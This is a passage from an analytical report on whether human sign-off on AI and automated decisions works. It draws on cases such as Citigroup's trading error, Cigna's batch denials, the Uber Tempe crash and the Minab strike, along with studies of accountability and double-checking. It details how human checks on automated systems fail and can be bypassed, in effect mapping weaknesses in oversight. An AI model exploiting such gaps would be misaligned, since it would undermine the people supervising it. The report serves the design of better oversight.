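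Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which split it into smaller sales to make over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe, 24 times the intended total, before the trader cancelled the order. Some share prices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and the bank lost about $48 million.

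According to the regulators' notices, the trader could have stopped the order at a pop-up window that listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the warnings without reading them. The long list made the most important fact, the size of the order, hard to find. A single line stating that the order was worth $444 billion would probably have been enough to alert the trader, who knew that it should be $58 million.

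The trader's failure to scroll is understandable, because people who often receive long lists of harmless warnings learn that reading them is seldom worthwhile. The bank also had no control that would reject the entire basket because of its size, whether or not anyone read the warnings.

The FCA fined Citigroup's London trading company £27,766,200. The PRA, which supervises the soundness of banks, imposed a separate fine of £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024). One of the rules the company breached requires effective controls on algorithmic trading. Unlike the court in Traunstein, these regulators punished the organisation for how it had designed the check.

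### Approval in bulk: Cigna, 2022

The US health insurer Cigna used software that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. When they did not match, one of its doctors could refuse payment. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

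Internal documents showed that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

An average over whole batches can't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim, but nobody can read 50 medical files in ten seconds. If the account is right, a doctor approved each refusal without making a medical judgement about the individual claim. The number of doctors and the quality of their training made no difference, because the procedure did not require them to use that training.

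Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that the process helped it pay doctors faster for common, low-cost tests. It also said that it paid most of the claims automatically, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they happened after treatment. The distinction between refusing payment and refusing care is fair, but a patient could still receive an unexpected bill.

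Patients could appeal a refusal as a further check, but according to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5 percent to do so. If that estimate was right, appeals would correct few wrong refusals, even if staff handled every appeal carefully.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue, without deciding whether Cigna had acted unlawfully.

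### What is still unknown about Minab, 2026

A strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab may become the most important case of this kind, but the public evidence does not yet show how the human check worked. The strike took place during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In that war, Maven, a Palantir targeting system that uses AI, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

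Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

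The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Without them, outsiders can't tell who approved the target, how old the information on the screen was, or whether the approver saw any warning. The officials' three explanations would call for different remedies. Outdated intelligence would resemble the Cambrian display, because careful people could have approved the target based on false information. Ignored warnings would be closer to the Citigroup case, and too much reliance on AI would be closer to the case of the Patriot crews.

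The pace of the strikes also does not show how long anyone spent approving the school as a target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked at the same time, and some targets may have been approved long before the war.

### When a person did stop the error

People do sometimes stop a machine error that could have had enormous consequences. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

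Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision: he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars showed no missiles. The radars were independent of the system, but they would have detected real missiles only some minutes later. He also said he had put the chances that the attack was real at about even.

People often claim more about Petrov than the evidence supports. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have rejected the alarm too. Much of the public record of his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. But he clearly had knowledge that the alarm did not contain, and he used it to reject the alarm even though the machine reported high confidence.

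His superiors did not reward him for this and, by his own account, reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, and it became widely known only in the 1990s. If the satellites' error had led to a war, the failure of the human check would have been obvious without his account.

The driver on the Cambrian line is a more ordinary success. He noticed the missing speed limit only after his train had passed the crossing, but his report led staff to the fault before anyone was hurt. His action is on record because the underlying failure was serious enough for RAIB to investigate. If a signaller had noticed the missing limits the night before and reloaded them, there might have been no published report.

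Accident reports alone can't show how often people catch software's dangerous errors. Suppose that software makes 1,000 such errors, people catch 990, and the other ten cause accidents. Investigators then write ten reports in which the person failed. Now suppose that people catch only 500, and that luck or other equipment prevents harm in another 490 cases. Investigators still write ten such reports, even though the catch rate is 50 percent instead of 99 percent.

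Successful checks also go unrecorded for reasons that have little to do with statistics. A dispatcher who rejects a bad plan for one train to overtake another may never learn that it was bad. A signaller who corrects a colleague's mistake by telephone may not report it, to keep the colleague out of trouble.

Aviation has a partial answer in confidential reporting. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected accounts of unsafe situations since 1976, including many that ended well. These reports are a poor basis for estimating how often people catch errors, because people choose what to report and cannot report errors they never noticed. They are more useful for learning which information helped someone notice a problem.

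### Common causes and different remedies

The table leaves out Minab, for which there are no official findings.

| Case | Was the machine right? | What could the person have used to spot the error? | Was it safe to wait? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Aibling | Yes | Lights elsewhere on the panel | Yes | Look for the cause first, and run the first train slowly |
| Cambrian line | No | For signallers, nothing on the screen | Yes | A technical check in place of the signallers' check |
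| Patriot | No | Very little in the time available | Not if the threat was real | More control for operators, and better displays and training |
| Austin | It stopped correctly, then accepted a wrong answer | Not yet published | Yes | Not yet decided |
| Citigroup | It blocked only part of the order | The amount the trader had meant to sell | Yes | A limit that rejects the whole order |
| Cigna | Disputed | The patient's file | Usually | None agreed |

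Except in the Patriot shootdowns, waiting would have done little harm. Train 79505 could have stood at Bad Aibling for a few more minutes, and the Waymo could have stayed behind the stop line until the bus moved. The person usually had time to prevent the outcome, but the procedure made it easy to continue without using it. The protection a safe default gives therefore also depends on how much evidence a person must provide before leaving it.

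Most of these people also had a plausible reason for what they did. A signal that does not clear can be faulty, a long list of warnings can be harmless, and a failure to reply can indicate an enemy. The wrong decision looked like routine work, so telling people to pay more attention would probably achieve little. In the clearest successes, Petrov and the Cambrian driver each had other information that did not fit what the machine showed.

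Only some of the cases support giving people more control. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to do more, but after the Cambrian failure, RAIB wanted signallers to stop performing a check that could not work. At Bad Aibling, the signaller had too much power, since he could override the interlocking by pressing two buttons.

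## Does naming the approver, or adding a second one, improve the check?

The signaller at Bad Aibling used a substitute signal twice within a few minutes, although he knew he would have to explain each use in a log. Investigators could see from the log whom to question, but having to fill it in did not prompt him to look for the route he had forgotten. In experiments, making people answerable for their decisions has sometimes improved their checking and sometimes made no difference, depending largely on what they expected to have to explain.

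### Answerable for what?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared several kinds of accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students used a flight simulation similar to the one in the NASA experiments. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors than those not held accountable for anything. Accountability for quick responses or for keeping the aircraft on course did not reduce these errors.

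A railway could easily choose the wrong kind of accountability. If it puts dispatchers' names on their approvals and then compares how fast they clear the queue, it holds them accountable for speed.

Accountability had less effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. This second result came from an analysis after the experiment, so it may only show that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

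Accountability may matter most when the machine is often wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an automatic aid that was 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not held accountable. Dispatching software should be right far more often than either aid, which leaves fewer errors for accountability to prevent.

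The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain a decision to someone who is well informed, whose opinion they don't know, and who is interested in how they reached it. When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. For example, a dispatcher whose manager is proud of the new software can please the manager by accepting everything it recommends.

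Holding approvers answerable for the quality of a check is different from blaming them for the result. Suppose one dispatcher compares a proposed overtaking with the signallers' log, finds no closure and accepts it, and a track fails after the train has passed X. A colleague accepts the next overtaking without reading it, and the trains run on time. A manager who looks only at results would question the dispatcher who made the check and not the one who skipped it.

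Blame for results can also make approvers too cautious. A dispatcher who is blamed for every bad overtaking they accept, while nobody notices the good ones they reject, has an incentive to reject more. In the earlier example, where an error adds ten minutes of delay and a lost overtaking adds two, becoming "quick to reject" prevents about 20 minutes of delay per 1,000 recommendations but adds about 300.

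A railway can avoid both problems by reviewing a random sample of approvals, regardless of the outcome. The reviewer would ask which information the dispatcher compared with the recommendation and whether it could have revealed an error. The screen design also matters. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability can erode if a computer system weakens its users' sense of responsibility. Recording the dispatcher's name will do little if the dispatcher feels that the software has already decided.

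### The arithmetic of a second approver

Many organisations ask a second person to check. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 9 percent of them (0.3 × 0.3). In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) expresses this as a rise in reliability from 70 to 91 percent, but points out that people who share a task are rarely independent.

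Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of errors when checking properly, but the second follows the first in 60 percent of cases and checks properly in the rest. When the first reviewer misses an error, the probability that the second also misses it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.72, or about 22 percent of errors. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces the share of missed errors by about eight percentage points, instead of the 21 points expected if the second reviewer always checked properly.

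Two reviewers can also miss the same errors without copying each other. Suppose that 20 out of 100 wrong recommendations involve closures missing from both reviewers' screens, and that each reviewer also misses ten of the other 80. Each still misses 30 percent. If they work independently, they both miss only about one of those 80, plus all 20 that involve the missing closures. Their joint miss rate is about 21 percent, almost as high as when the second reviewer usually follows the first, even though both worked conscientiously.

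Adding a second approver also blocks more correct recommendations. If each approver rejects 5 percent of them and either can stop a decision, together they reject almost 10 percent. In the example with ten wrong recommendations in 1,000, a fully independent second dispatcher catches two more errors and stops about 47 more correct recommendations. This is worthwhile only if an error is at least as bad as 45 minutes of delay, even before counting the second dispatcher's time. A second approver is therefore probably not worthwhile for ordinary overtakings, but could easily be for a command that bypasses the interlocking.

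### What happens when two people share a check

Skitka's experiment, described earlier for its training results, also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many automation errors as the students working alone. A companion study at NASA found that professional two-person crews also made such errors, but it had no one-person crews for comparison.

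These experiments did not measure how hard each person checked. Domeinski and colleagues measured this in 2007 and found that people checked an automatic system less often when they believed a partner was also checking it. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* examined whether two people still check better than one if each puts in less effort because the work is shared. Its 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Each had to check an automatic system's decisions against raw data while doing two other tasks. Some worked alone, while others shared the checking with a partner and knew that only the pair's result would count.

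Cymek's 2024 experiments used a different task, in which people searched 320 images, designed to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. In one version, the second inspector did not see the first one's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first, but the researchers had scripted them. These marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine letters unmarked.

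| Task | Measure | Working alone | Each member of a pair | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a chemical plant | Decisions fully checked | 78 percent | 59 percent | 87 percent |
| Searching images, first inspector's marks hidden | Letters found | 40 percent | 50 and 46 percent | 71 percent |
| Searching images, first inspector's marks visible | Letters found after the marks stopped | 36 percent | 44 and 34 percent | 67 percent |

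In the chemical plant, the difference between 78 and 87 percent could have been due to chance. Two people working independently, each as diligent as those working alone, would together have checked about 95 percent of the decisions. The plant's automation never failed in this experiment, so the figures measure how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and even a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. But when people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. This is probably the best experimental argument for recording names when two people share a check. Conte and Jacobs write in *Redundant systems influences on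 performance* that backup arrangements can "enhance or obscure accountability".

In the image search, by contrast, a second person clearly helped, even without individual feedback. The pairs whose marks were hidden found slightly more letters than two people working independently would have. They also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per session compared with 1.6.

This difference has several plausible explanations. A single careful person could check almost everything in the chemical plant, whereas people searching the images alone missed more than half the letters, which left plenty for a partner to find. The image searchers also had no other tasks. In earlier experiments that Cymek summarises, people doing several tasks checked much less when they could see the decisions of a reliable partner who had gone first, but not when those decisions were hidden.

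A signaller handling a disruption is more like the person juggling tasks. In DB's planned workflow, the signaller will also know that the dispatcher has already accepted the recommendation. The EU AI Act requires two people to "separately" confirm a biometric match, and this check would be safer if the second person could not see the first one's answer.

A lone approver of AI output is in effect a second checker, because the software has already given its answer. Gizmodo's *Study* describes an experiment in which people inspected circuit boards they believed a robot had already checked. They spent about as long looking as people working alone and felt just as responsible, but they found fewer defects. Logging how long A. Muster looked at the screen would therefore not have revealed this problem.

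Adding still more people may weaken the check. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable. Teams of two or three do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. The numbers depend on Sagan's assumptions, but someone who knows that four colleagues will also approve a decision has little reason to read it carefully.

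### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer better evidence of how a two-person rule works over years of routine use. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) is based on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital.

The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses skipped it or left it unfinished for only 6.5 percent. But just 36 doses, or 1 percent, received an independent check. For nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence them, such as the dose the first had calculated. The researchers call this a *primed* check.

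Where double-checking was mandatory, the study found no significant link between a double-check and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work better.

Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

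Voluntary checks looked more useful. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. They may have asked for help when something seemed odd, so the second nurse had a real question to answer. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general, or had more time. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

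*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's wards, helps to explain why the mandatory checks achieved so little. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, and the researchers describe the resulting checks as "performative at best". One nurse said of a dose that had not changed for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An unchanged dose usually is still right, which makes it hard to persuade people to repeat the calculation.

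Other hospitals have the same problem. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, time pressure, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of an available colleague. They also cite earlier work suggesting that each nurse may rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior one. They recommend that hospitals define what an independent check is, require it mainly in riskier situations and provide enough staff to do it.

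A railway that copied the two-signature rule without this advice could expect very good compliance figures and few extra errors caught.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Three people can all miss an error if they all believe the same wrong thing. On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics firm. It also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, repaying a loan that was not due until 2023.

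Judge Jesse Furman reconstructed the mistake in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021). Citibank required one person to enter such a payment, another to check it and a third, more senior person to approve it. Because of a software limitation, they had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and redirect the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. Redirecting it required changing three settings, but the person entering the payment changed only the one labelled "principal", and all three people believed that this was enough.

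The software warned them that money would leave the bank, but did not show how much. They expected the interest to leave, so the warning was consistent with what they thought they were doing.

Staff discovered the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others refused to give back about $500 million. Furman ruled in their favour, but an appeal court overturned his decision in 2022, giving Citibank the right to recover the money.

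The three people shared a false belief about the software, so their errors were not independent, and a fourth person with the same belief would have approved the payment too. If each had instead made independent careless slips once in 1,000 payments, all three would have overlooked the same payment only about once in a billion. The bank also knew who had entered, checked and approved the payment, which helped the court but did not prevent the payment.

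A useful second check would have relied on a different fact from the first. Someone who did not know the software could have compared the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million due that day. At X, a signaller who has taken the maintenance team's call also has a separate fact to check against.

### The moral crumple zone

When a check fails, the approval record identifies someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that responsibility often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the automated system. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

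One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Operators thought a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. This meant only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, which was stuck open. The operators did make mistakes, but blaming them alone leaves out the people who designed the panel.

A rule that every AI decision needs a named approver could create many more such positions. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* makes a similar point about public administration, where a person may be responsible on paper but rely too heavily on the machine in practice. If the closure of 567's branch is missing from every screen, A. Muster's signature makes it easy to blame A. Muster and overlook whoever maintains the closure list.

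Elish claims that the operator had little control and that others escape blame as a result. These two claims need separate evidence, because an operator can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others.

### The crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

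The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not correctly predict her path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The software detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, then waited for one second because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

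Vasquez could have watched the road, even though she could not have relied on the alert. The NTSB found that her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause.

The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a weak safety culture. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which the NTSB said made the poor supervision worse. The experiments on shared monitoring suggest that a second operator would not necessarily have doubled the attention on the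 road, but someone in the next seat could easily have noticed a colleague looking at a phone.

Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

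Elish's first claim therefore only partly fits this case. Vasquez had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and several seconds to act, much more control than the Patriot crews or the Cambrian signallers had. But Uber gave her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and hardly checked how she did it.

The second claim fits the criminal proceedings well, since Vasquez was the only person convicted even though investigators had identified serious failures by the company. It does not fit the investigation, which examined the company in detail. The same happened at Bad Aibling, where a court jailed the signaller and the accident investigators recommended changes to the equipment. Trials and safety investigations have different purposes, and naming an approver helps prosecutors much more than it helps engineers.

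### The case for naming someone anyway

Defenders of named approval can reply that it gives the approver power as well as exposing them to blame. A dispatcher who must sign off before one train overtakes another can refuse, making the train wait, whereas an employee whose consent isn't required can only complain. This argument is convincing where refusing is safe and the employer accepts refusals. It is weaker for a test driver who has to keep watching all evening, because the driver has no single decision to refuse.

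Victims also have a legitimate interest in knowing who is answerable. If every failure is the fault of "the system", the software company may blame the railway, the railway may blame the data, and the family may get neither compensation nor an apology. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. But the person who owes an explanation need not be the last one who touched the controls, who often could not pay compensation and has no power to prevent the next accident.

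Legislators can therefore place duties on several parties. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, makes the company behind a self-driving car's authorisation responsible for the car's safe operation. The person in the driving seat of an authorised car is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives itself, but still has duties, such as taking over when the car signals them to. A test car like the one in Tempe would not qualify for authorisation, because it depended on a person to watch the road.

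The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If defective software and a careless dispatcher together injure a passenger, the passenger can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the railway. The directive does not compensate passengers for delays.

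Britain already combines individual and corporate responsibility in banking. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has defined areas of responsibility, and regulators can punish managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent failures in those areas. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a move to a new computer system that had left many customers unable to use their accounts. He had not made sure the bank properly supervised the supplier running the new system. He was responsible for the quality of that supervision and senior enough to improve it.

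Financial regulators now seem to prefer this kind of accountability to approval of individual AI outputs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, had suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability. In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said it was unlikely to be realistic to rely on a person for every action by an AI agent (Seers, 2026). The law firm Burges Salmon quotes her as adding that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed".

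The regulators have a good argument for payments and trading, where software may act thousands of times a minute. But holding a senior manager accountable cannot stop a particular wrong payment. It gives the manager a reason to pay for limits, tests and competent staff, and works only if managers know what regulators expect. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach to AI in January 2026. The committee wanted guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of accountability and assurance that firms must provide.

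The argument also does not fully apply to railways. A signaller who knows about a closure can stop a bad overtaking in seconds, and a director's responsibility for the software does not replace that knowledge.

### Choosing between forms of naming and pairing

The evidence supports naming approvers individually if they know in advance that a well-informed colleague will review how they check. There is little evidence for just attaching a name to each decision, and none for judging approvers by speed. Individual feedback seems especially important when two people share a check, because without it they may do no better than one person.

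A second approver is worth having when a missed error could cause serious harm and the second person either has other information or searches independently for errors that one person often misses. The signaller can have information that the dispatcher lacks, and would contribute it more reliably if the system asked the signaller to enter or confirm known closures before showing that the dispatcher had accepted the overtaking. A second dispatcher checking the same closure list would add delay and another name to the record, but would still miss a closure that isn't on the list.

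The railway should also name the people responsible for the closure data, the staffing of the control room and the decision to use the software. They can correct problems that A. Muster can't see or has no authority to change. After a bad overtaking, an investigator could then question several people, including at least one who could prevent another one.

Most of this evidence comes from students in laboratories and nurses in hospitals, and no published trial has compared these arrangements in a railway control room. DB could run one when it introduces its digital workflow, for instance by hiding the dispatcher's decision from signallers in some areas until they have given their own.

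## Which decisions should need a signature, and what can replace it?

A sign-off is worth requiring if the errors it stops would cost more than the good decisions it blocks and the time it takes. The average value of reviewing one decision is

value = *p·c·H* − (1 − *p*)*·f·R* − *C*

where

- *p* is the probability that the output is wrong
- *c* is the catch rate
- *H* is the harm that rejecting a wrong output avoids
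- *f* is the false rejection rate
- *R* is the loss from rejecting a correct output
- *C* is the cost of the approver's time and the delay.

Suppose that 1 percent of outputs are wrong, and that reviewers catch 70 percent of the wrong outputs but also reject 5 percent of the correct ones. Each review costs €10, and rejecting a correct output costs €100. If a wrong output does €10,000 of harm, review prevents an average of €70 of harm per decision. False rejections cost about €5 per decision and the review costs €10, so the railway gains about €55. If a wrong output does only €1,000 of harm, review prevents €7 of harm per decision and the railway loses about €8. Review breaks even when a wrong output does about €2,100 of harm.

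The result also depends heavily on the share of errors the approver catches. With €10,000 at stake, review pays for itself only if that share is above about 15 percent. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, which would be slightly too few.

Better software makes review less valuable because there are fewer errors to catch and people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. If the error rate *p* falls to 0.1 percent and the catch rate to 50 percent, reviewing a €10,000 decision costs about €10 more than it saves.

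An automatic check also reduces the value of a sign-off. If a program removes eight of every ten wrong outputs before anyone sees them, reviewing the rest loses about €1 per decision, even with €10,000 at stake. A railway should therefore calculate the value of a sign-off after accounting for its other safeguards. It should also measure the review cost *C* when the control room is busy, because the delay while a decision waits for review can cost more than the time spent reading it.

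### Catastrophic harm and unknown error rates

The formula is much less helpful when an error could be catastrophic. Suppose a wrong output would do €1 billion of harm and the other figures stay the same. Review then gains about €685 per decision if one output in a million is wrong, but loses about €14 if one in a billion is wrong.

The software's record can't show which is true. After a million outputs without such an error, the real rate could still be as high as about three in a million, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Even that estimate assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, and a new timetable or software version could change them. The catch rate for such errors is just as uncertain, because there are too few errors to measure it.

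Requiring sign-offs as a precaution can be expensive. At €15 for each of 2,000 decisions a day, review costs about €11 million a year, which could pay for a lot of safety equipment. A catch rate of 70 percent would also still let through three in ten of the errors that cause disasters. Limiting the harm an error can do is usually more reliable. After the Bad Aibling collision, German railways did this by making the first train past a failed signal run slowly.

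The formula also treats each decision as separate, but a software fault can produce the same error hundreds of times. A dispatcher who notices the error once can get the fault fixed, so a single rejection may be worth far more than *H*.

### Alternatives to signing each decision

**Fixed safety limits.** Simple equipment can enforce a few rules that engineers have tested thoroughly. The interlocking prevents conflicting routes, and an electronic block prevents trains from being routed onto a closed branch. Both work as well at three in the morning or during a disruption as at any other time. But they enforce only what somebody has foreseen and entered, and they can't be used to choose the better of two safe plans.

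**Approval in advance.** A dispatcher could decide at 14:00 that, for the next hour, the software may let fast trains overtake slow ones at three named stations, provided that no train loses more than five minutes. Making one such decision an hour leaves time to think. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe air traffic tools that balance flights and controllers' workload up to seven days ahead, which gives people ample time to review the recommendations. But conditions can change after the approval. If a maintenance team closes 567's branch at 14:08, the overtaking at X stays approved unless the closure automatically suspends the approval.

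**Sign-off for exceptions.** Suppose ten of 1,000 decisions are wrong and each error costs €1,000. Reviewing all 1,000 costs about €8,000 more than it saves. If a simple rule picks out 100 decisions that include five of the errors, reviewing only those saves about €2,000 more than it costs, although the other five errors go unreviewed. The rule could pick out unusually long trains, or routes near a place where a maintenance team has called within the past hour.

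The software can also refer decisions to a person when its confidence is low. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for power grids that alerts operators in advance when the software has little confidence in its action. But software that hasn't received notice that 567's branch is closed will still have high confidence in the overtaking, so low confidence shouldn't be the only trigger for referral.

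A veto with a time limit avoids the delay of waiting for an answer, but it lets recommendations take effect unread. With a two-minute limit, about half of the recommendations in the earlier queue example would take effect before the dispatcher answered. A veto therefore suits decisions where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

Instead of requiring a signature for each overtaking, a railway could review 100 random ones afterwards each month to see whether the software had the right train lengths or favoured one company. The review comes too late for the trains in the sample, and it can miss rare errors. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 5 percent chance.

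**A second automated checker** could compare every plan with the signallers' log of maintenance calls, faster than a person and without getting tired. The Cambrian line failure shows why it would need its own source of data. The railway would also need a rule for what happens when the checker disagrees with a plan. Holding the train is a safe default, but if the checker is often wrong, staff will want to switch it off.

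### Judging before seeing the advice

Where a sign-off is still necessary, approvers may check better if they think about the problem before seeing the software's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

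Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and reasons immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

| Measure | Advice shown immediately | Designs that prompt thinking | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | 64 percent | 48 percent | Not applicable |
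| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8 percent | 27 percent | 49 percent |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56 percent | 57 percent | 42 percent |

The designs clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but they didn't improve the overall result. The averages imply that participants did slightly worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly about 67 percent of the time instead of 72. That trade is worthwhile only when errors are serious.

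The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs, so it isn't evidence that judging first works better than a short wait. The wait came before the advice appeared, unlike the forced delays that failed to help in the search experiments described earlier. When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so dispatchers may well dislike such a screen. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using these designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to make a large difference.

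The order of information seems to matter in other settings too. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of product reviews, AI summaries influenced people most when they came first. When people had already read other customers' reviews, the summary often did not change their opinion. An approver who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's advice could likewise ignore good advice as well as bad.

At X, the dispatcher could see that trains 1234 and 567 are approaching and choose which should go first before seeing the AI's recommendation. Doing this 40 times an hour would lengthen the queue, so it makes more sense to use it only for exceptional cases.

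A related approach is to offer the operator several options instead of a single recommendation. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI decision-support tool in a grid operator's control room, shows evidence for and against each one. The operator has to compare them, which makes it harder to accept one out of habit.

### Planted errors

The fictitious weapons described earlier are planted errors that airports already use every day. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88 percent at one European airport. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

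That 88 percent may overstate how well screeners would find a real weapon. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 test images from that airport, they judged 34 percent to have visible flaws or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for loose items in a tray and 8 percent for bags. Dispatchers could similarly learn to recognise fake recommendations, for instance if they always involve the same junction.

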